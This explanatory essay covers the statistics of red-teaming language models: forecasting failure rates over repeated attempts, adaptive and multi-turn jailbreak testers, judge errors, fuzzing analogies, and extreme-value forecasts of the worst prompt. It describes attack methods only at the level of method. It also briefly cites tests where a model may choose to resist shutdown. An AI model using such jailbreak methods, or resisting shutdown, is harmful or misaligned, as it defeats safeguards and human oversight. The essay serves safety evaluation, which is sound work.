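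Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, worked out how accurate the best possible estimate is. They measured error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance probability has to move along the interval from 0 to 1 to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With t attempts per unit, treating observed frequencies as the true probabilities gives an error of order 1/√t, however many units there are. Tian and colleagues reduced this to order 1/t, given enough units.

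Their method first estimates the average of p^k for each k up to t by counting groups of attempts, much as the combinatorial estimator does. It then uses a linear program to find a distribution whose moments are as close as possible to these estimates.

With t attempts per prompt, no method can reduce the error below order 1/t in general. For every t there are two distributions that have the same first t moments but are more than 1/(2t) apart. The results can't distinguish the two, so any estimate must be off by more than 1/(4t) on average for at least one.

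The guarantee can require an enormous number of units because its error bound multiplies the errors in the estimated moments by 3^t, or 59,049 for ten attempts. The method did much better in practice. Tian and colleagues took six or ten records from each of about 25,000 scheduled flights and estimated how the chance of a late departure varied between flights. Their estimate closely matched the distribution calculated from the full records, which had at least 50 departures per flight.

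Sometimes a few moments are enough. Tian and colleagues also used Norwegian data to ask whether some litters of puppies have a higher chance of males than others. The average of p was about 0.497 and the average of p² about 0.249. If every litter had exactly a 50% chance, the average of p² would be 0.25, the lowest possible when p averages one half. The chance therefore varied almost not at all between litters, and higher moments were unnecessary. If a red team's prompts all failed equally often, the team could likewise discover this from two attempts on each prompt and then safely use homogeneous extrapolation.

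In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019), Vinayak, Kong and colleagues studied a simpler method, which searches all possible distributions for one that makes the observed counts most likely. With N units, its error is also of order 1/t when t is at most about log N. Over a wide range of larger t, its error is of order 1/√(t log N), which they prove is the best possible. Matching moments fails in that range because the estimates of the higher moments are too noisy.

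For 100 prompts, log N is about 4.6, so ten attempts per prompt probably fall in the second range. In that range, increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000 reduces the error by only about 30%, if the formula's constant stays the same.

Vinayak and colleagues note that many distributions can fit the counts equally well. These distributions give the same expected number of prompts with zero, one or two failures in n attempts, but they can give different values of F(k) for k above n. A red team using this method should therefore report the range of forecasts from all the distributions that fit, not just the forecast from the one its software returns.

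An estimate can also have a small earth mover's distance from the truth and still give poor forecasts for many attempts. Suppose it assigns half of the prompts a failure probability of zero when the true probability is 1 in 1,000. The earth mover's distance is only 0.0005, but the forecast of F(1,000) is 32 percentage points too low. In general, the error in F(k) can be up to k times the earth mover's distance. A close match for flight delays is therefore weak evidence that forecasts for thousands of attempts will be accurate.

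### More attempts on some of the prompts

A red team can learn about higher moments without making more attempts on every prompt. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) points out that the first M moments are identifiable as long as some fraction of the units have at least M observations. For this to apply to prompts, the team has to choose at random which ones get the extra attempts, because prompts chosen for looking interesting may have different moments from the rest.

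Suppose the team makes 100 attempts on each of ten random prompts. The share of prompts that fail at least once is an unbiased estimate of F(100), whatever the mixing distribution. For the fictional model, this estimate has a standard error of 16 points. A beta-binomial fit to the same total number of attempts, ten on each of 100 prompts, has a standard error of only 7 points, but that figure is correct only if the mixing distribution is a Beta. With more attempts, the team could do both and see whether the two estimates agree.

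### What repeated runs reveal about agents

Research on AI agents has a related problem, with task length in place of the number of attempts. Agents complete long tasks less often than short ones, but the success rate falls more slowly with length than it would if every task had the same constant hazard. Zhao proves that results from one run per task can't support the conclusion some analysts drew from this, that an agent becomes less likely to go wrong as it gets further into a task. Differences in difficulty between tasks can flatten the curve, as differences between prompts do for U(k), even if the hazard never changes within a task.

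In Zhao's model, each task has a fixed difficulty Z, called a frailty, which multiplies the hazard throughout the task. An agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−Z × H(t)), where H(t) is proportional to t^k. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. With a suitable spread of difficulties for each value of k, k = 0.8, k = 1 and k = 2 can all produce exactly the same curve of success against length.

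Running each task twice separates them. The chance that both runs succeed is e^(−2Z × H(t)), which is also the chance that a single run succeeds with twice the accumulated hazard. Two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task lasting 2.4 hours if k is 0.8, 2 hours if k is 1, and 1.4 hours if k is 2. The team can therefore find k by comparing how often both runs succeed with how often single runs succeed on longer tasks.

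This works only if runs are independent at a given difficulty and difficulties have the same distribution at every task length. Interpreting k as a change within a task also requires the first steps of a long task to be as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao shows that we usually can't detect a violation of this last assumption from results recorded only at the end of tasks. If success rates fall with length, a model that makes the assumption can reproduce them exactly, even when the assumption is false.

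Zhao tested the assumption on chains of arithmetic steps with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each of 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that started with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The assumption therefore failed on this task, but it may still hold for the software tasks in METR's data.

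Zhao applied the method to METR's repeated runs. In the older data release, the results for all five of the most capable models suggested that the hazard rises during a task. In the newer release, Zhao could make a stricter comparison, using only runs started at different times, for five such models, and three gave the same result. If long software tasks also have harder first steps, the hazard could appear to rise without rising within any task. To tell the difference, evaluators would need to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, on tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps.

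## When do repeated attempts stop being exchangeable?

The forecasts so far assume that every attempt on a given prompt has the same failure probability, so the order of the results doesn't matter. Red-teamers often break this assumption by learning from refusals and reusing what worked, sometimes while the developer is still changing the system. A forecast of F(k), the share of prompts that fail at least once in k attempts, can then be too low or too high, depending on the cause.

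### Testers who learn

Repeated attempts stop being exchangeable when a tester reads each refusal before writing the next message, because attempt 20 can then draw on what the first 19 revealed. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly say that the assumptions behind their beta-binomial forecast don't cover such methods, and they give adaptive jailbreaking as an example. Their tests don't show how the forecast would perform with adaptive testers, because they used shuffled, stored attempts, and shuffling removes any effect of order.

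Forecasts are too low if the tester keeps learning after the sample ends. Suppose a tester makes ten ordinary attempts on each prompt of the fictional model, whose failure probabilities follow Beta(0.2, 1.8). The tester then finds an approach that multiplies every prompt's hazard, −ln(1−p), by ten. The next 90 attempts have the same effect as 900 ordinary ones, so F(100) is 73%. Even a perfect fit to the first ten attempts would give a forecast of only 57%.

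Forecasts are too high when a tester tries the best ideas first and then runs out of new ones. If repeating the old ideas never produces a failure on a new prompt, F(100) stays at 34%, the same as F(10).

Learning is hard to detect from the number of new failures, because new failures become rarer even when nobody learns. But exchangeability does limit how late first failures can come on average. A first failure on attempt 6 means five clean attempts, then a failure. Swapping attempts 5 and 6 gives an equally likely sequence with its first failure on attempt 5. A first failure on attempt 6 therefore can't be more likely than one on attempt 5, and the same holds for any two neighbouring attempts. Among prompts that fail within n attempts, the average position of the first failure can't exceed (n+1)/2, apart from sampling error. For ten attempts the limit is 5.5, and the fictional model's average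 is 3.6.

Results from a study of long conversations appear to exceed this limit. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine language models 700 academic questions. Whenever the first answer was correct, they challenged it with up to eight follow-up messages and recorded when the model first gave a wrong answer. Abandoning a correct answer is different from producing a harmful output, but the same statistics apply. Of 140 conversations they set aside for testing, 88 ended in a wrong answer, on average at turn 5.7. If the eight turns were exchangeable, the expected average would be at most 4.5, which is about five standard errors lower.

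Later turns were therefore riskier, and a forecast from the first few turns that assumed fixed probabilities would have been too low. It is less clear why the risk rose, because the follow-ups varied in kind. If the more persuasive ones tended to come later, the risk would rise even if the earlier turns had no effect.

Li and colleagues also fitted survival models to 36,951 turns to estimate how the hazard depends on the conversation so far. An abrupt change of content between consecutive messages was associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o. A large total change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, which they interpret as the model adapting.

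This interpretation is doubtful because longer conversations have more time to accumulate change, so large totals may result from survival rather than cause it. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change survived a median of 4.2 turns, while low-risk conversations lasted 7.8 turns or more.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied survival analysis to harmful tasks. An automated tester tried to get AI agents to carry out 44 tasks, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. For each prompt, the tester tried up to ten plans of up to ten turns each and stopped at the first failure. Within a plan, it adapted its messages to the agent's replies, so the turns are not exchangeable.

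Whole plans may still be exchangeable if later plans don't use the results of earlier ones. A red team can then count each plan as one attempt and define p_i as the chance that a plan ends in a failure. Talokar and colleagues plot the share of prompts with a failure within s plans, which is F(s) under this definition.

Their results show little sign of learning between plans. They scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed and kept the best score from the plans tried. For the five agents they tested in English, the average score after five plans ranged from 28 to 68 out of 100, and five more plans added only 3 to 5 points. Fixed differences between prompts would produce the same slowdown.

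The effect of adaptation within a plan is harder to measure. The agent running Qwen3-Next, an open model, scored 35.1 when it got each harmful request as a single prompt and 72.7 with the adaptive tester. But the adaptive tester had up to 100 turns per prompt, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a method may do better because it searches for longer, not because it uses the model's replies better. To isolate the effect of adaptation, a red team would need to give a non-adaptive tester the same number of turns.

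### A system that changes during the test

Developers patch models, update filters and ban accounts, sometimes in response to the red team's results. Attempts before and after a change have different failure probabilities, although attempts on the same version can still be exchangeable. A forecast that combines both versions will usually be too high for the new version if the update made the model safer, and too low if it made the model more permissive.

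An unnoticed ban is more dangerous, because it makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose the provider blocks the team's account halfway through a list of 100 prompts, and the judge scores every blocked request as no failure. For the fictional model, the measured F(10) would be about 17% instead of 34%, and forecasts for larger k would also be too low.

Timestamps help distinguish updates from learning by the tester. An update affects many prompts on the same date, regardless of how many attempts each has had. If a tester learns separately on each prompt, the failure rate rises with the attempt number, regardless of the date.

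A red team can also repeat a few prompts every day to check for changes. Prompts that fail about half the time are best for this. With 20 such prompts and ten attempts per prompt each day, the daily failure rate has a standard error of 3.5 points. An update that halved every hazard would cut that rate from 50% to 29%, which the team would notice immediately. Resistant prompts would probably show no failures before or after the update.

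### Methods carried from one prompt to another

If an attack works on prompt 7, a red-teamer will probably try it on prompts 8 to 100. Later results then depend on earlier ones, so the prompts no longer behave like independent draws from a mixing distribution.

Suppose a team has an even chance of discovering, early in the test, a method that multiplies every hazard by ten. If the team finds it, ten attempts have the effect of 100 ordinary ones and F(10) is 57%; otherwise F(10) is 34%. With 100 prompts, the team would report an estimate near one of these values, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and another equally competent team could report an estimate near the other. More prompts would reduce the standard error but wouldn't bring the two teams closer, because the difference comes from whether each team found the method. Forecasts made before anyone finds the method are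 too low for attackers who have it.

Carrying methods over can also make a measured rate too high for fresh prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as a process that uses a model, a set of prompts and a judge to construct ways of altering prompts. If the prompts used to construct the alterations include those used to measure the failure rate, the team has kept whatever happened to work on those particular prompts. To avoid this, the team can develop the method on a random part of the prompt list, then measure the failure rate on the rest without changing the method further.

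A test with similar prompts also gives less information than one with the same number of unrelated prompts. Talokar and colleagues' 176 prompts are four versions of each of 44 tasks. If the correlation between results for versions of the same task were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the 176 prompts would estimate an average only as precisely as about 70 unrelated ones.

When testers reuse methods from earlier prompts, the model fails more often on prompts they reach later. The team can check for this only if it shuffles the list before starting. If testers begin with the prompts that look easiest, the greater difficulty of later prompts may hide the improvement in their methods.

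### Testers with different skills

Different testers can get very different results from the same model. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* reported that human testers using multi-turn conversations succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences with published attack success rates in the single digits for automated single-turn attacks. The comparison changes both the tester and the number of turns, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tester's skill, and the defences are now old.

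How a team divides attempts among testers affects F(k) even when the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose an expert makes the model fail on a certain prompt in 18% of attempts and a novice in 2%. If the team picks one of them at random before each attempt, each attempt has a 10% chance of failure, and the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is 65%. If one randomly chosen tester makes all ten attempts, the chance is 52%. Attempts are exchangeable in both cases, but in the second case the prompt's apparent failure probability depends on who tested it.

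The error is harder to predict if testers choose their own prompts. If expert testers take the most resistant prompts, prompts look more alike than they are, and forecasts for large k tend to be too high. If they take the most promising prompts, prompts look more different than they are, and forecasts tend to be too low.

Random assignment removes this bias. If the team also records who made each attempt and gives some prompts to several testers, it can estimate how much each tester changes the hazard on the same prompt. Talokar and colleagues did this for languages instead of testers, using a survival model that compares results only within the same task. Across three models and six languages, they found a clear difference from English in five of 18 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash failed more readily in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and Qwen3-Next failed less readily in Hindi and Telugu. With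 18 comparisons at the usual 95% level, we would expect about one such difference by chance.

### Ten copies of one attempt

If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, ten attempts on a prompt produce the same result ten times. These results are exchangeable because swapping them changes nothing. De Finetti's theorem applies, with a mixing distribution that allows only failure probabilities of 0 and 1, so F(k) equals F(1) for every k.

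That forecast is right for users who send exactly the same text to the same deterministic model. It is usually too low for users who reword the request or use a higher temperature, because a prompt that never fails in one form may fail in another. Ten copies of each attempt give no more information about varied attempts than a single copy does, so the data barely constrain F(100) for varied attempts.

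The team can easily detect copies by saving the full outputs and counting the distinct ones. Verdicts alone are less conclusive, because ten refusals in a row may be ten different responses to a prompt that rarely causes a failure. If almost every prompt either always fails or never fails, the team should check whether the temperature is 0 or the server is returning stored answers.

Variation can also come from the tester. Talokar and colleagues set the agents' temperature to 0 wherever possible but ran their automated tester at 0.5 to vary its messages. A team that wants varied but exchangeable attempts can write a pool of wordings for each prompt in advance and draw one at random each time. The failure probability p_i is then an average over the pool, and the forecast applies to users whose wordings resemble those in it.

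### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly records a failure in 1% of attempts, independently each time. The chance of at least one recorded failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so the measured F(100) would be 63% when the true value is 0.

These errors don't break exchangeability. If the judge's false-positive rate is α and it misses a share β of real failures, each attempt on a prompt produces a recorded failure with probability

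p(1−β) + (1−p)α.

The probability of a recorded failure is the same for every attempt, so the theorem and the estimators still work, but they now describe the failures the judge records. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the true criterion for success, which they call an "oracle" because testers generally can't consult it directly. A red team wants to know how often attempts meet the true criterion, and a good fit to the judge's verdicts doesn't show that those verdicts match it.

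If the judge misses no real failures, the chance of a clean record after k attempts is (1−p)^k × (1−α)^k, so the recorded U(k) is the true U(k) multiplied by (1−α)^k. The table shows the effect of a false-positive rate α of 1%.

| Attempts k | Recorded F(k), model that never fails | True F(k), fictional model | Recorded F(k), fictional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 40% |
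| 100 | 63% | 57% | 84% |
| 1,000 | above 99.99% | 73% | above 99.99% |

The errors are hard to notice in the pooled rate, since 11% is close to 10%, and become obvious only when the team extrapolates. Missed failures matter much less, because a prompt that can fail once can usually fail again. If the judge misses one real failure in ten at random, F(100) for the fictional model drops by only about one point.

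It also matters whether the judge's errors are independent. If a judge misreads every harmless answer to 1% of prompts and makes no other mistakes, its average false-positive rate is at most 1%. Because the errors are all on the same prompts, they add at most one percentage point to F(k), however large k is.

Independent false positives set a minimum for the recorded hazard. After 100 clean attempts, the fictional model's true chance of failure on the next attempt is 0.2%, but the recorded chance is 1.2%. If the rate of new failures levels off, the team should read some of the outputs before concluding that the remaining prompts are similarly vulnerable.

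Published checks of judges often report precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct. Talokar and colleagues had people check 260 verdicts on whether the agent had completed a stage of a plan. The judge's precision was 0.99, and it caught 94% of the real completions. If half of the 260 cases were real completions, the false-positive rate was also about 1%, based on only one or two errors. A single error matters less in their study than this rate suggests, because a plan counts as a failure only after the agent has completed every stage.

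Checking every recorded failure takes little work when failures are rare. In 1,000 attempts on the fictional model, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would record about 100 real failures and nine false ones, so a person would have to read about 109 outputs. Adding a second judge with the same error rate would also help if the two judges' errors were independent. Both would then wrongly record a failure in only 0.01% of harmless attempts, and the measured F(100) for a safe model would fall from 63% to 1%. However, two language models may make the same mistakes, so a human reader is safer.

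The team can measure the judge's false-positive rate directly by giving it outputs the team knows are harmless. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts need a rate far below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless outputs with no false positives.

### Lessons from software fuzzing

Software testers have studied the effect of adaptive search in fuzzers, tools that look for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. If a fuzzer finds no bugs, the remaining risk is the chance that the next input would reveal one. To bound this risk, *STADS* (2018) treats each program behaviour as a species and borrows methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. The chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is then an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability.

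The Good-Turing estimate is the standard estimate of the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour. It divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs, and it relies on exchangeability. Suppose each input produces one behaviour. If any of the n inputs was equally likely to have come last, the chance that the last one produced a new behaviour equals the expected share of inputs whose behaviour no other input produced.

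The estimate also works for red teams if we treat each prompt as a species and each round of one attempt per prompt as a sample. In ten rounds on 100 prompts, about 12 prompts make the fictional model fail exactly once. Dividing 12 by the ten rounds gives an estimate of 1.2 prompts that will produce their first failure in the next round. The true expected number is 1.1.

Greybox fuzzers, the most popular kind, break exchangeability by design. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and generates variations on it, much as a red-teamer builds on a partial success. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, explains that each saved input changes the distribution of later inputs, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators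 substantially understate the remaining risk in this setting. An engineer who stops testing when these estimates reach the intended level of safety might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to actually achieve it.

Researchers call this error adaptive bias, and it isn't clear how quickly it goes away. Liyanage reports a mathematical result that the bias shrinks as the fuzzer generates more inputs, under assumptions he considers realistic. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, caution that it might instead level off or grow again. They plan to compare fuzzers that start from the same inputs, with feedback on in one and off in the other.

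Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that the bias can also go in either direction. They reduce it by dividing the record into short windows and shuffling the inputs within each. Shuffling leaves the counts unchanged but removes the trend within a window, so the standard estimator applies to the window's average behaviour. They then extrapolate the trend across windows. In week-long runs on five programs, this method's error was at least ten times smaller than a standard ecological method's on four of the five.

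Dependence between the things being counted causes a different error. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme developed an estimator that accounts for links between parts of a program. A tester who used Good-Turing to decide when to stop would test for seven times longer than one who used their estimator. Ignoring dependence therefore made the remaining risk look too high, while ignoring adaptation made it look too low, so a red team can't assume that its errors are all overestimates or all underestimates.

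Fuzzers can run billions of inputs, enough to estimate a trend from many short windows. A red team with ten attempts per prompt can't do this for each prompt. But it can compare a search that uses feedback with one that doesn't, as in fuzzing, because this doesn't require many attempts on any single prompt.

### Checks on the order of attempts

A red team can test whether the attempts on each prompt are exchangeable without assuming anything about the mixing distribution:

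1. For each prompt, count the failures in the second half of its attempts, and add up the counts.
2. Shuffle the results within each prompt and calculate the total again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and see how often the shuffled total is at least as high as the real one.

The usual test of the fictional model, with ten attempts on each of 100 prompts, produces about 100 failures. In the shuffled data, the number of failures in the second half of the attempts averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. If the attempts are exchangeable, a real total of 58 or more therefore has only about a 3% chance. The test is not very sensitive, because failures would have to be almost 40% more common in the second half than in the first for the team to have an even chance of seeing such a total.

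The shuffle must keep each result within its own prompt. If the team has recorded the tester and the model version, it can also restrict the shuffle to attempts that share both. If the trend then disappears, it probably came from a change of tester or version. A remaining trend suggests that individual testers are learning or that something else is changing.

The shuffle gives the wrong answer if the team stops testing a prompt at its first failure, because the failure then always comes last. The same problem arises if the team uses past results to decide which prompt to try next. For records that stop at the first failure, the team can instead check whether the average position of first failures exceeds (n+1)/2, as long as it gave every prompt up to n attempts. Continuing after the first failure on at least a random subset of prompts is better.

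A red team can check for change over time by splitting each prompt's attempts by date and calculating the correlation between the early and late failure counts across prompts. The random split that Lin and colleagues used can't detect such a change. For the fictional model, with five attempts in each half, the correlation should be about 0.71. If random halves give this value but early and late halves give a much lower one, which prompts fail most often is changing, as with the temporary differences between people in an epidemic.

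Even if the results pass all these checks, the tester may start to learn later, or the attempts may all be copies of one another. A non-adaptive sample avoids some of this uncertainty. Before testing starts, the team picks a random subset of prompts, writes a pool of wordings for each, and fixes the number of attempts. It then runs the attempts in random order on one model version and changes nothing in response to the results. The estimators apply to this sample, and testers can adapt freely on the other prompts.

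The difference in F(10) between the two samples estimates how much adaptation adds, if both use the same number of attempts per prompt and the same judge. With 50 prompts in the non-adaptive sample and ten attempts on each, F(10) for the fictional model has a standard error of 6.7 points. If the adaptive sample also has 50 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 points, so the team could reliably detect only a large benefit from adaptation. For example, it would usually detect an increase in F(10) from 34% to 57%.

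## How far do tested prompts predict failures on untested ones?

A red team can't learn how the model responds to untested prompts just by rerunning its own. It has to assume that tested and future prompts are exchangeable draws from the same supply. If that supply is effectively endless, de Finetti's theorem lets the team treat all the prompts as independent draws from one mixing distribution.

If a team tests 100 prompts and users later send 10,000 more, exchangeability alone implies that each of the 10,100 is equally likely to have the highest failure probability. There is therefore a 99% chance that the team never tested the worst prompt. How much worse it is than the worst tested prompt depends on the mixing distribution.

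### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a team tries each of n fresh prompts once and sees no failures. If the average failure probability is m, the chance of this result is (1−m)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average failure probability is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the average were higher, a test of this size would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

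Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to public safety benchmarks. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. With no failures on the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review, which has 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%.

The n in the rule is the number of fresh prompts, not attempts. If a team makes ten attempts on each of 100 prompts and sees no failures, a bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, would be too low. If every prompt either always fails or never fails, the nine extra attempts per prompt add no information and the bound is 3%. If the prompts' failure probabilities instead follow a Beta distribution with the fictional model's correlation of 1/3 between attempts, the bound is 0.74%.

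### Prompts chosen to provoke failures

The rule applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from, and red-teamers write prompts that they expect to cause failures rather than sampling from ordinary use. The bound may often hold for ordinary users too, since their requests are tamer, but that is an extra assumption. Ordinary users can run into failures that the team wasn't looking for, such as a model agreeing with whatever a leading question implies. A developer may also have trained the model to refuse well-known attack prompts, so that it passes those and fails on a rewritten version.

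Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the distribution of test prompts to that of real traffic, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment. For example, suppose the model always fails on one kind of prompt and never on any other, and that this kind makes up 0.1% of the test distribution but 90% of real traffic. A test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of including none of that kind and so producing no failures, yet the model would fail on 90% of real requests.

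That case is extreme, but the two distributions also differ in practice. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, by two measures of text similarity. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

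### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even with the right distribution, a bound on the average is little help to a developer who worries about the worst prompt in a large deployment. Anthropic's researchers forecast the highest failure probability among n future prompts from a much smaller test. They assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each of the m tested prompts.
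2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share S of all prompts that score higher than each. For the i-th highest, this is i/(m+1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten points. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts have higher scores.
5. Set S = 1/n, solve for ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

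The straight line implies a power law, in which −ln p is inversely proportional to n^(1/a). Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^(−8), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). Testing ten times as many prompts has halved the exponent. If that continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability of at least 1%, one in 100,000 has at least 10%, and one in a million has at least 32%. A team that tested 1,000 prompts might never have seen a failure, yet it would have good reason to expect some in a large deployment.

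The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of many draws, suitably rescaled, approximately follows one of three types of distribution, including the Gumbel. The chance that a Gumbel variable with location μ and scale β exceeds x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)). For large x this is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in x.

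The theory doesn't guarantee that ten test scores will lie on the line that fits more extreme scores. For example, the maximum of many normally distributed scores also approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the normal tail keeps curving. Anthropic expects a Gumbel in particular by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the main argument for the method is that it worked in tests.

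It suits the fictional model well. When failure probabilities follow Beta(0.2, 1.8), the share of prompts above p shrinks roughly like (1−p)^1.8 as p approaches 1, so ln S is almost exactly linear in ψ. A line through the exact scores that one prompt in ten and one in 100 exceed predicts that one in 10,000 has a failure probability above 98.6%, and the true value is 98.1%. A red team couldn't fit this line with ten attempts per prompt, however, because any prompt that failed all ten times would get an infinite score.

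### How the forecasts did

Anthropic avoided most of the sampling by choosing failures whose probability can be computed from the model's token probabilities. The researchers picked 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and wrote one harmful sentence about each. Computing the probability that the model answers a prompt with exactly that sentence takes a single pass through the model. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts asking for the information. The researchers then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among up to 90,000 prompts, on four models from 2024 or earlier. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 prompts, drawing some of the 100,000 more than once to reach that number.

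They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a given failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
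| Chance of at least one failure if each of n prompts runs once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest failure probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. (The paper's introduction gives 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.) The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, some around 10^(−30), so a huge relative error may not matter. Errors were smaller with more tested prompts. For a deployment of 10,000 prompts, the average error was 2.2 powers of ten with 100 tested prompts and 1.3 with 1,000.

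The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of the probability of a harmful answer, because the model can word one in many ways. In a smaller experiment that was closer to what a red team measures, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecast's average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later prompt would exceed the highest rate in the test. When no tested prompt failed more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases.

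In another experiment, which involved no attackers, the researchers wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability, across prompts, that the model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the normal distribution. Its answers may not match what it does when it acts freely.

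The largest extrapolations in these experiments covered about three orders of magnitude. A developer with billions of requests would have to extrapolate several orders of magnitude further. Anthropic didn't test that, since checking the prediction would take millions or billions of prompts. The experiments also didn't cover attackers who adapt to the model, or any difference between test and deployment prompts other than their number.

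### Too high on average, too low when a kind is missing

Anthropic's forecasts of the highest failure probability leaned towards caution, as they were too low only 34% of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why, and why a developer shouldn't count on that caution. It splits the forecast error into three parts.

Part of the overestimate would occur even if the true tail were perfectly straight. The method assumes that the share of prompts scoring above the highest of 100 test scores, S, is one in 101. That is the correct average for S, but the line is fitted using ln S, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). On the logarithmic scale, the highest of 100 scores is on average as rare as one in 179. The method therefore treats the top scores as more common than they are, which makes scores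 appear to rise too fast as prompts get rarer. Fitting ln S to the scores, instead of the scores to ln S, adds to the effect. When deployment has 100 times as many prompts as the test, the average forecast matches the highest score expected among 4.6 times as many prompts as deployment will have.

Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias on average but not the scatter. For a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, they show that no other forecast from the same ten scores could reduce the mean square of this part of the error by more than about half.

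Curvature also causes some of the error. If scores rise more and more slowly as prompts get rarer, the line overestimates them, and if they rise faster and faster, it underestimates them.

The remaining part appears when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test happened to miss, and it always makes the forecast too low. This can happen even when the tested prompts are a fair sample from the right distribution. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the line describes only the others. A deployment of 10,000 prompts would contain about ten, so the forecast would be badly wrong.

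*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that appears to describe an earlier version of this work, presents over-prediction as typical. In the later paper, Schwarzer and Niekum added a test on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was instead too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 powers of ten).

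In Anthropic's misuse experiments, all the prompts about a substance came from the same instruction to the same model, so there were probably few rare kinds of prompt for a sample to miss. Real users write more varied prompts. A developer forecasting failures in real traffic should therefore give more weight to the WildChat result, although it covers only one fairly narrow type of failure.

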